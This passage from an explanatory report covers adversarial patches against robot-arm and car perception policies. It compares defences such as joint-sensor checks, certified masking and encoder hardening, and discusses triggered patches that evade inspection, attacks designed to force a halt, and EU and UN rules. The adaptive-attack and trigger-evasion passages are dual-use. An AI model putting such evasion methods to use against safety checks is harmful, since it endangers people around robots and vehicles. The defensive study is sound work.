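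The researchers also recomputed their patch against the retrained policy, and the 28.6% comes from this harder test. However, they kept the same objective, which targets the attention that the training protects. An attacker who knew about the training might do better with a patch that disturbs the features of the target object without attracting attention.

### Comparing the camera with other evidence

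A patch can change what the policy perceives, but it can't change the readings of the sensors in the robot's joints. Wang and colleagues at the University of Arizona use this to check the camera. From the joint readings, the shape of the arm and the camera's position, a program calculates which tiles of the image should contain the robot. It then examines the policy's visual features to find which tiles look like the robot to the encoder, and measures the mismatch:

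$$D = \sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k\, r_k^2}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of the robot-like evidence in tile $k$, and $r_k$ is the distance from that tile to the nearest tile where the robot should be. If all the evidence lies on the arm, $D$ is zero. If a quarter of it lies 100 pixels away and the rest lies on the arm, $D$ is 50 pixels. When $D$ exceeds a threshold, the program finds the tiles that contribute most to the mismatch and makes the encoder ignore them, a few at a time, until $D$ is small again.

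A real arm performing one pick-and-place task succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch and 5 of 20 with one. The defence detected the patch in all 20 attacked trials and raised the number of successes to 16. In simulation, it raised OpenVLA's success rate from almost zero to between 40% and 75%, depending on the attack and the suite. It also detected the picture of the second arm much better than Jedi did, with an average score of 0.97 on OpenVLA.

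The team then gave an attacker full knowledge of the check and added $D$ to the attacker's objective. Patches that still made tasks fail remained detectable, and those that avoided detection did little more harm than random noise. This result is encouraging but covers only one type of attack on one policy in one suite.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the check can miss a patch that changes how an object looks to the policy but not how the robot looks. The attack by Ye and colleagues that made an arm pick up a watch instead of a toy bee might be an example. The check also needs a calibrated camera that films the arm, so it wouldn't transfer directly to a car, whose cameras mostly film the road.

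A second camera allows a simpler comparison. In *Phantom Menace*, Lu and colleagues say newer policies resist interference better because they use several cameras. Under medium simulated blur, OpenVLA, which has one camera, completed almost no tasks, while OpenVLA-OFT completed 68% and π0 89%. However, the policies also differ in other ways, and DRIFT made π0 fail by attacking only the wrist camera. An extra view gives little protection if the policy has learned to rely on the attacked one, or if the system doesn't compare them.

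The stripe patterns exploit the comparison that stereo cameras constantly make between two views. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective against these patterns. They propose using the matching scores to find and suppress doubtful distance estimates.

Comparing successive images, as a car's tracker does, can remove brief errors. This adds delay, because the system needs several consistent images before it accepts a change. The tracker attacks on cars also showed that a short disturbance can corrupt the memory meant to smooth it out.

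A pattern on the lens stays in the same place in the image while the scene moves, which makes it easier to detect. Averaging many images from a drive would blur the scene into a fairly even background and leave the pattern visible as a fixed blob. Dirt and raindrops would also show up, but a driver would want to remove those anyway. This check has no tight deadline, since the sticker is usually there before the trip begins.

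The next table compares the main defences for robot arms. The tests used different policies and attacks, so the rows don't give a ranking.

| Defence | Success under attack, before and after | Success without a patch, before and after | Extra time | Attacker who knew the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertVLA, real arm | 40% → 60% | Up to half of clean runs lose the guarantee | At least 27 policy runs per decision with 25 masks | Covered by the guarantee, up to the size limit |
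| RECLAIM, simulation | 0% → 53% | 69% → 68% overall, 50% → 30% on long tasks | 0.28 s per step on average | Not tried |
| Joint-sensor check, real arm | 25% → 80% | 68% → 68% in simulation | One comparison per image, more after an alarm | Tried, with little success |
| Detect and Suppress, ten appearances, simulation | 26% → 32% | 54% → 55% | A small calculation per image | Not tried |
| EDPA's extra training, simulation | 0% → 34% | 75% → 73% | None | Unclear |
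| Structure-aware training, simulation | 0% → 71% | 76.8% → 76.5% | None | Tried, with the same objective |

Hardening the encoder looks like the best starting point on this evidence, because it works from the first image and has little downside in normal use. A check against the joint sensors could then detect some of the patches that still fool the encoder. No one has tested the two together, and the strongest result for each comes from the team that designed it.

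### Patterns that look harmless during an inspection

Triggered patches make inspection much less useful, because tests of the scene find nothing wrong until the trigger is present. In the L-HAWK study, detection software missed nearly all the inactive patches. A scratched lens that takes effect only under headlights raises the same difficulty. Inspectors would have to try many lights, sounds and objects, and could still miss the trigger.

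Checking every image while the robot works avoids this problem, but the defence then has to detect the active patch and respond within a few action chunks, or within a fraction of a second in a moving car.

The trigger can also invalidate CertVLA's mathematical guarantee, which assumes that everything the attacker changes fits inside one small square. The blur that activates TPatch affects the whole image, and the laser stripe in L-HAWK crosses it from side to side. A mask could still hide the printed patch, but the policy would have to work with an image disturbed by the trigger. Hardening the policy may work better if the training images include such disturbances, as they did when Lu and colleagues retrained policies on simulated interference.

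### When stopping is what the attacker wants

If a robot can't trust its camera, the obvious response is to stop. This usually costs a robot arm little more than time, but for a car in fast traffic or a drone in the air, an abrupt halt can be the most dangerous choice available. A designer can compare the costs with a simple rule, which is to stop if

$$q\, C_{\text{go}} > C_{\text{stop}}$$

where $q$ is the probability that an attack is under way, $C_{\text{go}}$ the expected harm from carrying on under attack and $C_{\text{stop}}$ the harm from stopping. If carrying on would be 100 times as harmful as stopping, the robot should stop when $q$ exceeds 1%. If it would be only twice as harmful, the robot should stop when $q$ exceeds 50%.

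A low threshold leads to many unnecessary stops. Horiba and colleagues measured two false-alarm rates, the lower of which was about 0.4%. At that rate, 500 checks would produce about two false alarms. This matters little if each alarm only briefly weakens one internal feature, but it would be unacceptable if each one halted a production line.

Halting at every alarm also gives the attacker an easier target. FreezeVLA makes a policy output inaction, and half a second of stereo stripes triggered emergency braking, so some attackers gain from a stop. If the robot halts at every alarm, these attackers only need a pattern that sets off the detector, and making one may require no access to the policy's weights. A printed copy of a published patch could be enough, even if the robot's hardened policy would otherwise have ignored it.

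A graded response reduces this risk. The robot could first cover the suspicious region of the image and continue slowly, then rely on another camera or on lidar, and stop only if the sources still disagree. An arm could also return to an earlier posture and try again. This may help, because the failed runs in the recovery study had lost time and position but no objects. A car has fewer options, because it needs a safe place to stop and enough reliable sensing to get there.

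Slowing the arm also shifts the timing in the defender's favour. A slower arm travels less distance during the same detection delay, so it has less movement to undo. The slower speed also gives a person more time to notice the pattern and remove it, which no software in these tests could do. The attacker still causes some delay, but must keep the pattern in view to do so and risks being seen.

### What the law requires

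Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model err, as adversarial patches are. The EU postponed these duties in 2026. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems on the act's list of high-risk uses, and from August 2028 to other high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the act takes full effect. The act leaves the detailed requirements for cars to vehicle-approval law, where UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to run a certified cybersecurity management system and to assess and reduce the risks to each vehicle type.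 In the EU, that regulation has covered new vehicle types since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024. Neither law requires a test with adversarial patches or sets a maximum time for detecting one.
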